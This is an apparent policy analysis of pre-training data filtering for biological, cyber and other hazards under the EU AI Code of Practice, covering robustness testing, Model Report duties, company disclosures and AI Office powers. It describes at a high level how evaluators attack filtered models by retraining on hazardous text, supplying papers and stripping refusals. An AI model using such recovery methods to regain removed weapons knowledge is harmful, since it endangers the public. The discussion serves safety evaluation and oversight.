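- **Whether the mitigation works as planned:** evaluators check samples of what the filter kept and removed, and test whether the finished model lacks the knowledge.
- **Whether anyone has got round it:** they retrain the model on hazardous text, give it papers and search tools, and look for outsiders who have done the same.
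- **Whether its effectiveness will change:** they consider whether fine-tuning will become cheaper, or whether someone might publish a suitable collection of documents.

Under Appendix 3.2, evaluators must match the skill of the misusers in the signatory's risk scenarios and the tools the model is likely to have in use. If the scenario involves a well-funded group with a biologist, a few jailbreak attempts by a generalist would not be enough. Unlike most attackers, the developer's own evaluators can retrain the model on the documents the filter removed. If it still performs badly, that is strong evidence of robustness. The evaluators would need tight security, because if the retraining works, it produces the dangerous model that the filter was meant to prevent.

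A classifier can score well on test documents and still filter training data poorly. At Anthropic, the classifier that did best on machine-written test documents was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so Chen and colleagues tried using it to recheck documents that a cheaper one had flagged. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to lower that score. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents differed too much from real training data. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made a good filter noticeably less effective.

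#### The missing unfiltered model

The effect of filtering is hard to measure because there is usually no unfiltered model to compare with. Evaluators can measure the effect of refusal training by testing a version of the model without it, and Appendix 3.4 gives them access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. But if a developer filters its data before pre-training, every version of the model has been pre-trained on filtered data. The Code doesn't require the developer to train an unfiltered model for comparison, which would take a second pre-training run.

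Even small experiments are expensive. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of processor time for each 6.9-billion-parameter model. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that such work is rare in public research because of the cost and time. She said private AI companies could afford it but reveal little about their pre-training.

The missing comparison matters less for deciding whether a model is acceptable than for deciding whether the filter made it acceptable. Suppose a filtered model scores 45 on a biology test with a tier at 60, even after evaluators have retrained it and given it the relevant papers. The model is below the tier whether the filter worked or the model was poor at biology. The cause matters when the company trains a larger model. If the filter kept the score down, it may do so again, but if the first model was just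 weak, the larger one could pass 60 with the same filter.

A signatory has several substitutes for a full twin:

- **Pairs of small models.** This is what Chen and colleagues trained. The company can repeat the comparison at several sizes and project the trend, with a wide margin for error.
- **An earlier unfiltered model.** This costs nothing extra, but other changes between the models may explain the difference.
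- **Two versions from one starting point.** The company trains a single model for most of the run, then continues with filtered data in one copy and unfiltered data in the other. Moonshot's comparison may have worked this way, since K3.1 Pro builds on K3. It only measures the effect of filtering in the later stage.
- **The cost of retraining.** Evaluators measure how much hazardous text the filtered model needs before it reaches a dangerous level. This doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, but it directly addresses the robustness that Measure 5.1 requires.

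For an open-weight model, the amount of retraining needed to recover the filtered knowledge is probably the most useful of these, because it estimates what an attacker would have to do. However, the estimate is only as good as the evaluators' attack. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that its attacks show the least an attacker could achieve, and that a better method might recover more. The safety margin in Measure 4.1 has to cover that possibility.

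### Which risks and release strategies it suits

The table gives a judgement for the four compulsory risks, based on the experiments so far.

| Risk | Model on the company's own servers | Published parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **CBRN weapons** | In combination, as a backup to refusals and classifiers | In combination, as the main safeguard; alone only in narrow cases |
| **Cyber offence** | In combination, as a minor addition to monitoring and vetted access | Not enough alone, and may not be enough with other safeguards |
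| **Loss of control** | In combination, mainly with added examples of good behaviour | The same, with little evidence on hostile retraining |
| **Harmful manipulation** | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

The case for filtering is strongest for biological weapons and open-weight models. Filtering is the only mitigation in these experiments that withstood thousands of steps of hostile retraining, and a developer can add circuit-breaking to make it harder for the model to use documents supplied to it. The evidence on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons is thinner. Chen and colleagues included these weapons but did not test retraining, so a signatory would have to do much of that testing itself.

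Filtering alone could be enough for an open-weight model if it stays safely below the relevant tier after capable evaluators have both retrained it and given it documents. No model in *Deep Ignorance* withstood that combination. A signatory could still pass if its model were too weak to turn the recovered facts into a workable plan, but the signatory would then be relying on the model's general limitations as much as on the filter.

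To limit the risk of hacking, an open-weight developer may have to withhold the model's parameters or release a less capable model. Persuasion, like hacking, draws on abilities that a useful model needs, so filtering seems unlikely to do much against harmful manipulation either. A company that keeps its parameters private has more options. It can put most of its effort into monitoring and access controls, and filter the subjects whose loss would inconvenience the fewest legitimate users.

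## What must signatories report to the AI Office about filtering?

A signatory that uses filtering as a safety mitigation must tell the AI Office what it did, how the filter meets Measure 5.1 and where it falls short. A signatory that doesn't filter has no express duty to explain why. The main document is the Model Report, due when the model goes on the market, but the duties start earlier, with the Framework, and continue for at least ten years after release.

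| Document | When the AI Office receives it | What it would contain about filtering |
|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | Within five business days of the signatory confirming it | Filtering in outline, if the signatory plans it or would need it at some risk tier |
| **Model Report** | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions | What the filter does, how it fulfils Measure 5.1 and its limitations |
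| **Updated Model Report** | Within five business days of the signatory confirming the update | Anything that has changed |
| **Serious incident reports** | First report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Any failure of the filter that contributed to the incident |
| **Detailed description of safety mitigations** | On request | The filter in detail |
| **Record of key decisions** | On request | The decision to filter or not, if it was a key decision |
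| **Model Documentation** | On request | How the company cleaned and filtered its data in general |

### The Framework

Samwald and colleagues define a Framework as "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The five business days might therefore run from a board meeting. The AI Office gets the full, unredacted text of the Framework and of every update.

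The Framework only has to describe mitigations at a high level, which can mean little detail in practice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its template for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), mainly on the chapter. The summary in the template's August version lists training-data filtering as a safety mitigation, alongside staged access and transparent chains of thought, but doesn't specify which data the developer would filter. The summary in the November version requires only "sufficient safety mitigations". METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code and is not its idea of a good framework.

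Measure 1.1 calls for a description of "implemented and planned processes and measures". METR reads this fairly strictly, taking it to include how the signatory will comply with Commitments 2 to 6. On that reading, a company that plans to filter its next model's data for safety reasons should mention the plan in its Framework even if it hasn't tied the filter to a particular tier.

The part of the Framework most useful for supervising filtering may be the company's forecast of when it will have a model above its current highest tier. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to justify it and state its assumptions. If a company expects to reach a new biological tier in early 2028 and names filtering as a mitigation for that tier, the AI Office can ask in 2027 whether the filter will be ready before pre-training starts. Few of the other documents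 would give the AI Office reason to ask this in time.

### The Model Report

The main duty is in Measure 7.3, which requires signatories to describe "all safety mitigations implemented", how they fulfil the requirements of Measure 5.1, and their limitations. To show that a filter meets Measure 5.1, a signatory must explain why the filter is robust enough for the way it will release the model. A signatory doesn't have to list routine cleaning for data quality, but it can't use unlisted cleaning to show that a risk is acceptable.

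Several other parts of the Model Report would also contain information about a filter:

- **Training data (Measure 7.1).** The signatory describes the training method and data at a high level, and how they differ from those of its other models on the market. A company that filtered biology out of its newest model but not the one before should probably say so here.
- **Model versions (Measure 7.1).** If the company offers trusted laboratories a version trained on the removed documents, it must describe how that version's risks and mitigations differ.
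- **Reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2).** The signatory gives a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For an open-weight model that depends on a filter, one such condition is that somebody publishes a good collection of hazardous text for retraining.
- **Test results (Measure 7.3).** The signatory reports all results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples could show whether a filtered model admits that it doesn't know something or makes up an answer.
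- **External reports (Measure 7.4).** The signatory includes any available reports from independent evaluators, who may have tried to restore the missing knowledge themselves.

Measure 7.3 also calls for comparing the model's risks with mitigations in place to its risks when evaluators have drawn out everything it can do. When the mitigation is a data filter, this comparison shows only how much of the removed knowledge the evaluators managed to put back, unless the company also trained an unfiltered model.

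Under the last part of Measure 7.3, the signatory outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how later and more advanced models may differ, and which new or materially updated mitigations it plans for them. This outline would include any plan to filter the next model's pre-training data. Such a plan is weaker than a promise in the Framework because, under the recitals, the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change.

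### The permitted delay

A signatory must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

The interim report needs to contain only the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and any material changes to the risk landscape (Measure 7.5). The description of safety mitigations falls under Measure 7.3, so the company can submit it later. If a company publishes an open-weight model on Monday 1 March 2027 and uses the whole delay, the full description of its filter is due on 22 March, by which time thousands of people may have downloaded the parameters.

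The gap is smaller if the filter is the company's main safeguard, because a detailed justification of why the risk is acceptable would have to mention the filter. But the company could leave the filter's limitations and most of the test results until the full report.

### When a signatory must update the report

A signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Samwald and colleagues give five examples, most of which could affect a filter. The signatory might train the model further or connect it to a search tool that supplies papers the filter removed. A researcher might publish an easier way to restore filtered knowledge, which would cast doubt on the signatory's tests.

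The company has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update after it learns of the problem. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, such as the search tool, the company must finish the update and a full risk assessment before it makes the change available.

For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this in any of three cases:

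- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as access to tools) haven't changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that meets the chapter's conditions, for every systemic risk the company has identified.

The first exception could apply to an open-weight model whose parameters stay the same. The company would still have to watch for outsiders who retrain it, because a successful attack could undermine the company's case for accepting the risks and trigger an update at any time.

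If the model is involved in a serious incident, the signatory must report on the causes, including "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". The first report can leave this out, as long as it appears in the follow-up reports, which are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, or in the final report, due within 60 days of the resolution. A company whose filtered model helped someone make a pathogen might therefore take weeks to explain whether the filter missed the relevant documents or an attacker supplied them.

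### Records for later requests

Under Measure 10.1, a signatory must keep a detailed description of its safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and give it to the AI Office on request. The classifier's threshold, the word list and the samples that reviewers checked would fit in this description, whereas the Model Report might only summarise them.

As evidence that it followed the chapter, the signatory must also keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in its management of systemic risk. If it relies on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method to comply, it must keep track of its reasons for choosing that method too. It doesn't have to keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks.

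It is unclear how long a company must keep this second set of records. The ten-year rule comes directly after the list of detailed descriptions and before the paragraph on key decisions, so read literally, it applies only to the descriptions. But a company could hardly use a deleted record as evidence, which is a reason to keep both sets for the same period. The retention period matters because a decision not to filter would appear only in the second set.

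### What the public sees

Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A published summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the safety mitigations. The signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its mitigations less effective if published. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

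A company could probably satisfy this reporting requirement with a sentence stating that it filtered the pre-training data for hazardous biology. It would have good reason to withhold the classifier's threshold and a list of the topics the classifier missed, since both could help someone restore the removed knowledge. It would have less reason to withhold the fact that it filtered, or a broad summary of its robustness test results.

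### Relief for small companies

Small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may give less detail in their Model Reports, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. According to the recitals, the AI Act also allows exemptions from some reporting commitments, and exempt companies can still report voluntarily.

Commitment 7 lets small companies report in less detail, but a small company that filters must still list the filter among its mitigations and state the filter's limitations. It might do this in a paragraph where a large company would write several pages. The case for a short description is weaker if the company publishes the parameters of a highly capable model, because the danger from such a model doesn't depend on the company's size.

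### The separate duty to document training data

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers to document their models, and *Annex XI* lists what the documentation must contain. This includes, where applicable, information on the training data and "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". It also includes the key design choices in training, with the rationale and assumptions behind them. The level of detail must suit the model's size and risk profile, which suggests that a model with systemic risk needs more detail.

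This duty is law, so it applies to Meta and xAI even though neither signed the transparency chapter. The usual exemption for open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk.

Signatories to the transparency chapter can use a ready-made form. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains the Model Documentation Form, in which four fields are relevant to filtering:

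| Field | Content | Recommended length | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data curation methodologies** | How the company processed the data it acquired, including cleaning | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model |
| **Measures to detect unsuitability of data sources** | Any methods for detecting unsuitable sources, such as illegal content | 400 words | AI Office and national authorities |
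| **How data was obtained and selected** | Methods of obtaining, selecting and annotating data | 300 words | AI Office and national authorities |
| **Decision rationale** | How and why the company made key design choices in training | 200 words | AI Office and national authorities |

A filter for hazardous biology doesn't fit neatly into any of these fields. The form's example of cleaning is removing irrelevant content such as advertisements, which has little to do with safety. The field on unsuitable sources gives child sexual abuse material and unlawfully processed personal data as examples, whereas a virology journal is legal and useful. Its wording is still broad enough to cover the journal, because the examples are not exhaustive ("including but not limited to") and the test is whether a source is unsuitable for the model's intended uses.

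The choice of field affects who learns about the filter. Signatories must give the information on data curation to companies that build on the model, in line with Annex XII of the EU AI Act (2024), while the information on unsuitable sources goes only to authorities. A developer worried about attackers might describe the filter under unsuitable sources and mention only routine cleaning under data curation. A company that builds software for vaccine laboratories could then be unaware that the model knows little virology. The company can ask for further information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the signatory must normally answer within 14 days, subject to protection of its trade secrets.

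The AI Office receives the form only if it asks. It must give the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for items that are strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. The signatory must keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model went on the market.

### No duty to explain the absence of a filter

Measure 7.3 covers the mitigations that a signatory has implemented. A company that never filtered its data for safety has no filtering to describe, and the chapter does not require it to explain why it didn't filter.

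The drafters did require such explanations elsewhere in the Model Report. Signatories must explain their substitute security measures, and those that used no independent external evaluator must justify how they met the conditions for doing without one. The drafters had a plausible reason for not extending this requirement to safety mitigations, since otherwise a company that used three of the eight examples in Measure 5.1 would have to explain why it did not use the other five.

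If the AI Office first learns from the Model Report that a company relied entirely on refusals and classifiers, pre-training is already over and it is too late to discuss whether to filter the training data.

The AI Office may still learn indirectly that a signatory decided not to filter. The signatory must justify accepting the risk, and a weak justification would give the Office reason to ask about filtering. In the earlier example, Company B, which publishes its model's parameters, is more exposed to this than Company A, which keeps its model on its own servers.

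The record of key decisions may also contain information about filtering, since whether to filter the pre-training data of a model that will be good at biology is arguably a key decision in managing its risks. But a company that never considered filtering may have no decision to record. The Model Documentation Form is more informative because it has a field for methods of detecting unsuitable data whether or not the company used any. If the field is empty, the AI Office can infer that the company may not have used any. The Office can also ask providers directly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

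The asymmetry gives companies a mild incentive not to present filtering as a safety mitigation, because those that do must list the filter's weaknesses and answer questions about them. For most companies, this incentive is probably small compared with the benefit of having another argument that the risk is acceptable.

### What an entry might look like

The table shows how Company B might describe its filter in a Model Report. In the earlier example, its unfiltered model scored 57 on a biology test, and the next tier starts at 60, so the company trained a new model on filtered data. All the figures are invented.

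| Item | Company B's entry |
|---|---|
| **Target material** | Methods for enhancing, growing or dispersing 40 listed pathogens |
| **Method** | A word list flags documents, a classifier scores them from 0 to 1, and the company removes those that score above 0.8 |
| **Share removed** | 30 million of 10 billion documents (0.3%) |
| **Check of removed documents** | 620 of a random 1,000 were harmless |
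| **Check of kept documents** | 10 of a random 100,000 were hazardous |
| **Biology test, no attack** | 36, compared with 57 for the unfiltered model |
| **Biology test, under attack** | 45 after retraining on hazardous text, 44 with relevant papers supplied, 49 with both |
| **Cost to legitimate users** | 58% correct on specialist virology questions, down from 70% |
| **Known gaps** | Scanned pages that the software could not read; documents in less common languages; no filtering of fine-tuning data |
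| **The case for release would fail if** | Someone published a larger or better collection of hazardous text than the one used in the tests |

The two checks allow a rough estimate of how much the filter missed. If 38% of the removed documents were hazardous, the filter caught about 11.4 million. If 10 in 100,000 of the kept documents were hazardous, it missed about one million, so it caught roughly 92% of the hazardous material. Because the second figure depends on only ten documents, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 86% to 96%. Even if the filter caught 92%, the million documents it missed would give a capable model a lot of material to learn from.

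The attack scores matter more for the decision to release. Company B's safety margin is ten points. With retraining alone, the model scores 45, or 55 with the margin, which is five points below the tier. With retraining and papers together, it scores 49, or 59 with the margin, which is one point below. An official who saw only the first result would think the model much safer than an official who saw both. Company B would have to report both, because Measure 7.3 covers all results relevant to understanding the risk. A company that never ran the combined attack would have only the lower score to report.

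Much of the entry goes beyond what the Code expressly requires in a Model Report, since the measures do not mention thresholds, the share of documents removed or error rates. Company B could instead write one sentence saying that it had used a classifier to remove documents on dangerous pathogens, that the model stayed below the tier in tests that included fine-tuning, and that the filter might have missed some documents. This would briefly address description, robustness and limitations. The recitals call for detail in proportion to the risk, so the AI Office could object that one sentence is too little for the main safeguard of an open-weight model. The AI Office would have a weaker case for objecting if Company A wrote the same sentence about a filter that only backed up its classifiers.

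### Do providers have too much discretion?

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, thinks the current rules leave providers too much room. Its *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, says providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks. Their methods, baselines and formats therefore differ, which makes their evaluations hard to compare. Evaluations also cover special forms of access, such as programmes for trusted users, less consistently, and the AI Office can see little of how providers respond to new findings.

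Several of GovAI's nine recommendations would improve reporting on filters. Companies would report how well their safeguards perform and how robust they are against biological misuse, so Company B would have to give all three attack scores. They would link each capability threshold to a named response, writing "filter the pre-training data for these subjects" in their Frameworks instead of "appropriate mitigations". They would also evaluate the model versions they offer to trusted users, including any trained on the removed documents, and use a standard format to report how much a model helps someone with biological work. GovAI presents the recommendations as ways to meet the Code's general requirements, though some would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revision of the Code.

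Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, makes the broader criticism that the Code names the stages at which companies must disclose something but lets them define what is relevant, so a company can comply while disclosing little. She is mainly concerned with value judgements that look like technical ones. For example, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes, choosing to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than risk missing one. She finds this choice defensible, but OpenAI's document did not identify it as a choice.

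A filter's threshold is a similar case. Company B's choice of 0.8 is partly a judgement about how much virology to give up for safety, and no test can determine the right balance.

Martino Lena proposes that the next revision of the Code introduce a public, regulator-owned taxonomy of the points at which companies make such judgements. Companies would locate each of their decisions in the taxonomy and give the principles behind it. The AI Office could then compare companies, see which were consistent outliers and challenge their reasons. She does not want the Office to dictate the decisions or set a standard for a good justification.

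If the taxonomy included the decision whether to filter pre-training data, it would remove the asymmetry, because companies that did not filter would also have to explain their decision. A company could still give a bland reason, such as "we balanced safety and usefulness", but the AI Office would at least have a statement to question and compare with other companies' answers.

The AI Office could also improve reporting by issuing guidance, without waiting for a revision. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* suggests judging another item in the Model Report, the specification of how a model should behave, partly by whether it includes every intended principle, priority and refusal topic that could significantly affect systemic risk. A similar test for the entry on filters might be whether it covers every known gap that could significantly affect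 the risk. The European Commission's October 2026 analysis of Commitment 8 contains a detailed checklist for allocating responsibility, and the same format would suit Measure 7.3.

### The case for flexibility and confidentiality

Standard formats also have drawbacks. A form designed for filters that remove whole documents would not suit filters that remove individual words, and researchers are still developing both. The share of data removed is easy to compare but means little, since a company that starts with a small, carefully chosen collection may have less to remove. If the AI Office treated a high share as a good sign, companies would have a reason to use blunter filters, contrary to what the recitals encourage.

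More reporting also takes time from the people who build and test the safeguards. A paper by the Joint Research Centre (2026), the Commission's scientific service, examines the related problem of how AI evaluations can provide useful information about risks without imposing an excessive burden. It applies EU law's three steps of proportionality (suitability, necessity and balancing). The first step is to check whether an evaluation provides enough information about a specific risk. By that standard, the AI Office would have a good case for requiring Company B to report its combined attack score, which nearly changed the decision to release the model, but a poor one for requiring the same test of every company that filters as a precaution.

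Confidentiality is a better argument against publication than against reporting to the AI Office. Company B's list of known gaps would help an attacker, and its filtering methods may be valuable to competitors. But Article 78 of the Act obliges the AI Office to protect trade secrets and keep the information secure, and the chapter already requires companies to submit Model Reports without commercial redactions. Some risk of a leak remains, so a company would be wise to describe the removed documents in the Model Report without attaching them. It could let officials inspect a sample on its premises if they needed to check the classifier's results.

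## What have signatories disclosed, and how can the AI Office check it?

Signatories have published little about filtering training data for safety. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it had filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data for an open-weight model, but it does not mention filtering in the public summary of its Framework. Anthropic mentions filtering in its account of how it trained Claude Fable 5, but does not link it to a risk. The AI Office can demand more information than companies publish, and it can test their models itself. It is less clear whether the Office can inspect the training data, which it would need to do to confirm that a company had applied its filter.

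### An early disclosure about gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in the same month that the Article 55 duties began to apply. In its model card, a document on the model's training and testing, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters for CBRN material (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025).

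That sentence identifies the risk, the stage of training and the type of filter. It gives no figure for how much data OpenAI removed or how much the filter missed.

The word "reusing" also implies that OpenAI already had a CBRN filter when it prepared the data for gpt-oss. Stella Biderman told Fortune that OpenAI had also hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers. A filter has to do more once a model's parameters are public, so an official checking the gpt-oss filter would want to know whether OpenAI had made it stricter for the release.

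### OpenAI's Framework

OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of its Framework under the Code. It sets three risk tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second CBRN tier if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention once someone connects it to the necessary equipment.

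OpenAI covers safety mitigations in two paragraphs. In wording close to the Code's, it commits to "appropriate safety mitigations" that take account of how it releases and distributes the model. It also undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. It mentions classifiers, automated detection and human review, but as ways to find out whether it needs further measures. OpenAI does not mention training-data filtering, and it refers to training data only in the section on security, as an asset it protects from unauthorised access.

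That security section is far more specific. OpenAI lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, rate limits, staff screening and penetration tests, under headings that match those in the Code's security appendix. The difference mirrors the Code, which is firmer about security measures than about safety mitigations.

The summary also doesn't link any tier to a mitigation. OpenAI may have committed to filtering in the full Framework, which goes to the AI Office, but outsiders can't tell.

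They also cannot tell when OpenAI would reconsider its training data. OpenAI gives two examples of occasions for lighter checks: the release of an updated model and evidence that a model's risk profile has changed. The list does not include a check during pre-training, but OpenAI does not present it as complete.

### Anthropic's documents

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has one framework for regulators and another for its own policy. It published the Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with the same Californian law and "other regulatory requirements", and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it said the framework covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, it had added harmful manipulation to the list on its Transparency Hub, which summarises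 its commitments. The list then included all four of the Code's compulsory risks, so Anthropic has probably adapted the framework to the Code.

The hub lists nine techniques for assessing and mitigating risks, such as threat modelling, red-teaming and consulting experts. It does not list filtering. Its absence is weak evidence about whether Anthropic filters its training data, because nearly all nine techniques are for finding risks rather than reducing them.

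Anthropic mentions filtering in *Claude Fable 5*, the system card (its term for a model card) that it published in June 2026 for two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" throughout training. Deduplication removes repeated text and mainly improves quality. Classification could mean separating hazardous documents from harmless ones, or good writing from spam. The phrase "throughout the training process" suggests filtering at more than one stage, but Anthropic does not specify in the card what it removed at each stage.

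According to the card, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same parameters. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to vetted partners that defend critical software, and offers Fable 5 to everyone with additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The difference between the two therefore can't come from the training data. Whatever Anthropic filtered out, it presumably left in enough about hacking to make Mythos 5 useful to defenders, and it relies on the safeguards to keep those skills from other users.

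In Anthropic's study of CBRN filtering, Chen and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered data. The experiment does not prove that the company has used such a filter on a model it sells.

### Google, xAI and the earlier comparisons

Two comparisons of company practice from 2025 provide a baseline. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (July 2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues looked for quotations relevant to each of the chapter's measures and separately listed the measures with fewer than three quotations. This method is better at finding neglected measures than at showing which mitigations companies prefer, because a company that describes only its refusal training still provides a relevant quotation for Measure 5.1.

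The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, compared eight developers in November 2025. Its entries on safety mitigations cover the following:

- Google DeepMind develops and assesses mitigations, reviews a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) before deployment, and updates both afterwards if necessary.
- xAI uses safety training, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and filters on inputs and outputs. Its Grok 4 model had narrow filters for biological and chemical weapons, and relied on system prompts for radiological and nuclear ones.
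- OpenAI deployed GPT-5 with refusal training, monitoring classifiers and action against abusive accounts.
- Anthropic's standard for its riskier models called for several layers of defence, monitoring, rapid fixes and special arrangements for trusted users.
- Meta, which has not signed the Code, gave examples that included fine-tuning, staged release and "misuse filtering". The last probably means filtering requests and answers.

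The institute found no public safety framework for the other three, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The comparison does not mention training-data filtering for any company. This is poor evidence that none of them filtered, because the institute summarised each company's mitigations in a paragraph or two and left out the gpt-oss filter, which OpenAI had disclosed three months earlier. The comparison also does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or Mistral AI, all of which have signed the Code.

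Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have published the frameworks they wrote for regulators, and Z.ai has published one it co-wrote for open-weight models. The frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI, the signatories in this group, give more detail on tiers, incidents and governance than on data. OpenAI's short statement about gpt-oss is still more specific about filtering than its later Framework summary.

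| Company | Source | Filtering of training data | Risk | Stage | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | gpt-oss model card, August 2025, as quoted by Fortune | Named as a safety measure | Harmful content, especially hazardous biology | Pre-training | None in the quoted statement |
| **OpenAI** | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Not named | – | – | – |
| **Anthropic** | *Claude Fable 5*, June 2026, description of training | Named, purpose not stated | None stated | "Throughout the training process" | None in that description |
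| **Google DeepMind** | Future of Life Institute's comparison, November 2025 | Not named | – | – | – |
| **xAI** | The same comparison | Not named | – | – | – |

"Not named" may mean that the company does not filter for safety, regards its filter as routine data cleaning, or prefers to keep it secret. Moonshot, which has not signed the Code, has published more useful figures than any in the table, because it released its model's scores on a hacking test both with and without the cuts to its training data.

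### Why companies disclose so little

Biderman told Fortune that AI companies avoid revealing details of pre-training for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. The copyright concern applies to filters in particular, because describing in detail what a company removed also shows what it had collected. For example, if a developer reported removing 12,000 papers from one virology journal, the journal's owner would learn that the developer had copied them.

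The AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but many have offered only sketchy information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers that disclose so little about their training data are unlikely to volunteer a good description of what they filtered out of it.

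### Asking the company

The AI Office usually begins with informal discussions. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not sufficient. It has held them with providers since 2025. A company may therefore have explained its filter to the AI Office in some detail without the public hearing about it.

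The first formal power is to request information. *Article 91* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider for the documentation drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or for "any additional information" the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, what information the Commission wants and when it is due. The Act's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to make a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

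For a training-data filter, the Commission could ask for:

- a statement of whether the company filtered to reduce a systemic risk, and at which stages of training;
- the classifier, its threshold and its measured error rates;
- a list of any data sources that bypassed the filter;
- the records of which files the model read during training;
- random samples of the documents that the filter kept and removed.

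Descriptions and error rates clearly count as information. A request for actual documents goes further, but the wording seems broad enough to allow it if the Commission needs them to assess compliance. That condition is easier to meet for an open-weight model that depends on its filter than for a model whose developer filters only as a precaution or not at all.

A formal answer should be more reliable than a sentence in a system card, because the Commission can fine a provider for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Even a company with no obligation to filter could be fined for falsely claiming that it had. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

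### Testing the model

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may, after consulting the AI Board, evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's powers as designed to escalate, starting with requests for information. That order is compulsory only when the Office is assessing compliance. When it investigates a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel, it doesn't first have to show that a company's answers were inadequate.

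The Commission's implementing regulation on evaluations has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under it, the Commission may demand access to a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, as well as ordinary access through an interface. It may also inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission's access can match or exceed that of the provider's employees.

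Evaluators who have a model's parameters can test a filter seriously, because they can remove the model's refusals and run the same kinds of retraining test as a signatory's own evaluators. Through the public interface, an official who asks about a pathogen may learn only that the model refuses to answer. If the company has already published the parameters, the AI Office can download them.

The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements for the access, including speed and throughput, and require the provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluators. With that logging on, a company could find out which subjects the AI Office was testing and prepare its next model for those questions.

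#### Does access include the training data?

The regulation doesn't name training data among the things the Commission can demand, but the Commission may still be able to ask for it. The list isn't exhaustive, and "all levels of access granted to employees" might include training data, since at least some employees must have access to it.

The argument against access to training data is that Article 92 gives access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A model learns from its training data but does not contain it, and an implementing regulation cannot extend a power beyond what the article grants. On this reading, a provider could hand over the model's parameters and refuse access to the data.

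The provider would have a weaker case for withholding the filtering program, because Article 92 expressly mentions source code. The program would show which rule the provider wrote, but not whether every document passed through the filter. Article 91 looks like the safer legal basis for requesting the documents themselves, since it covers "any additional information" and is not limited to the model.

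### What each kind of evidence can show

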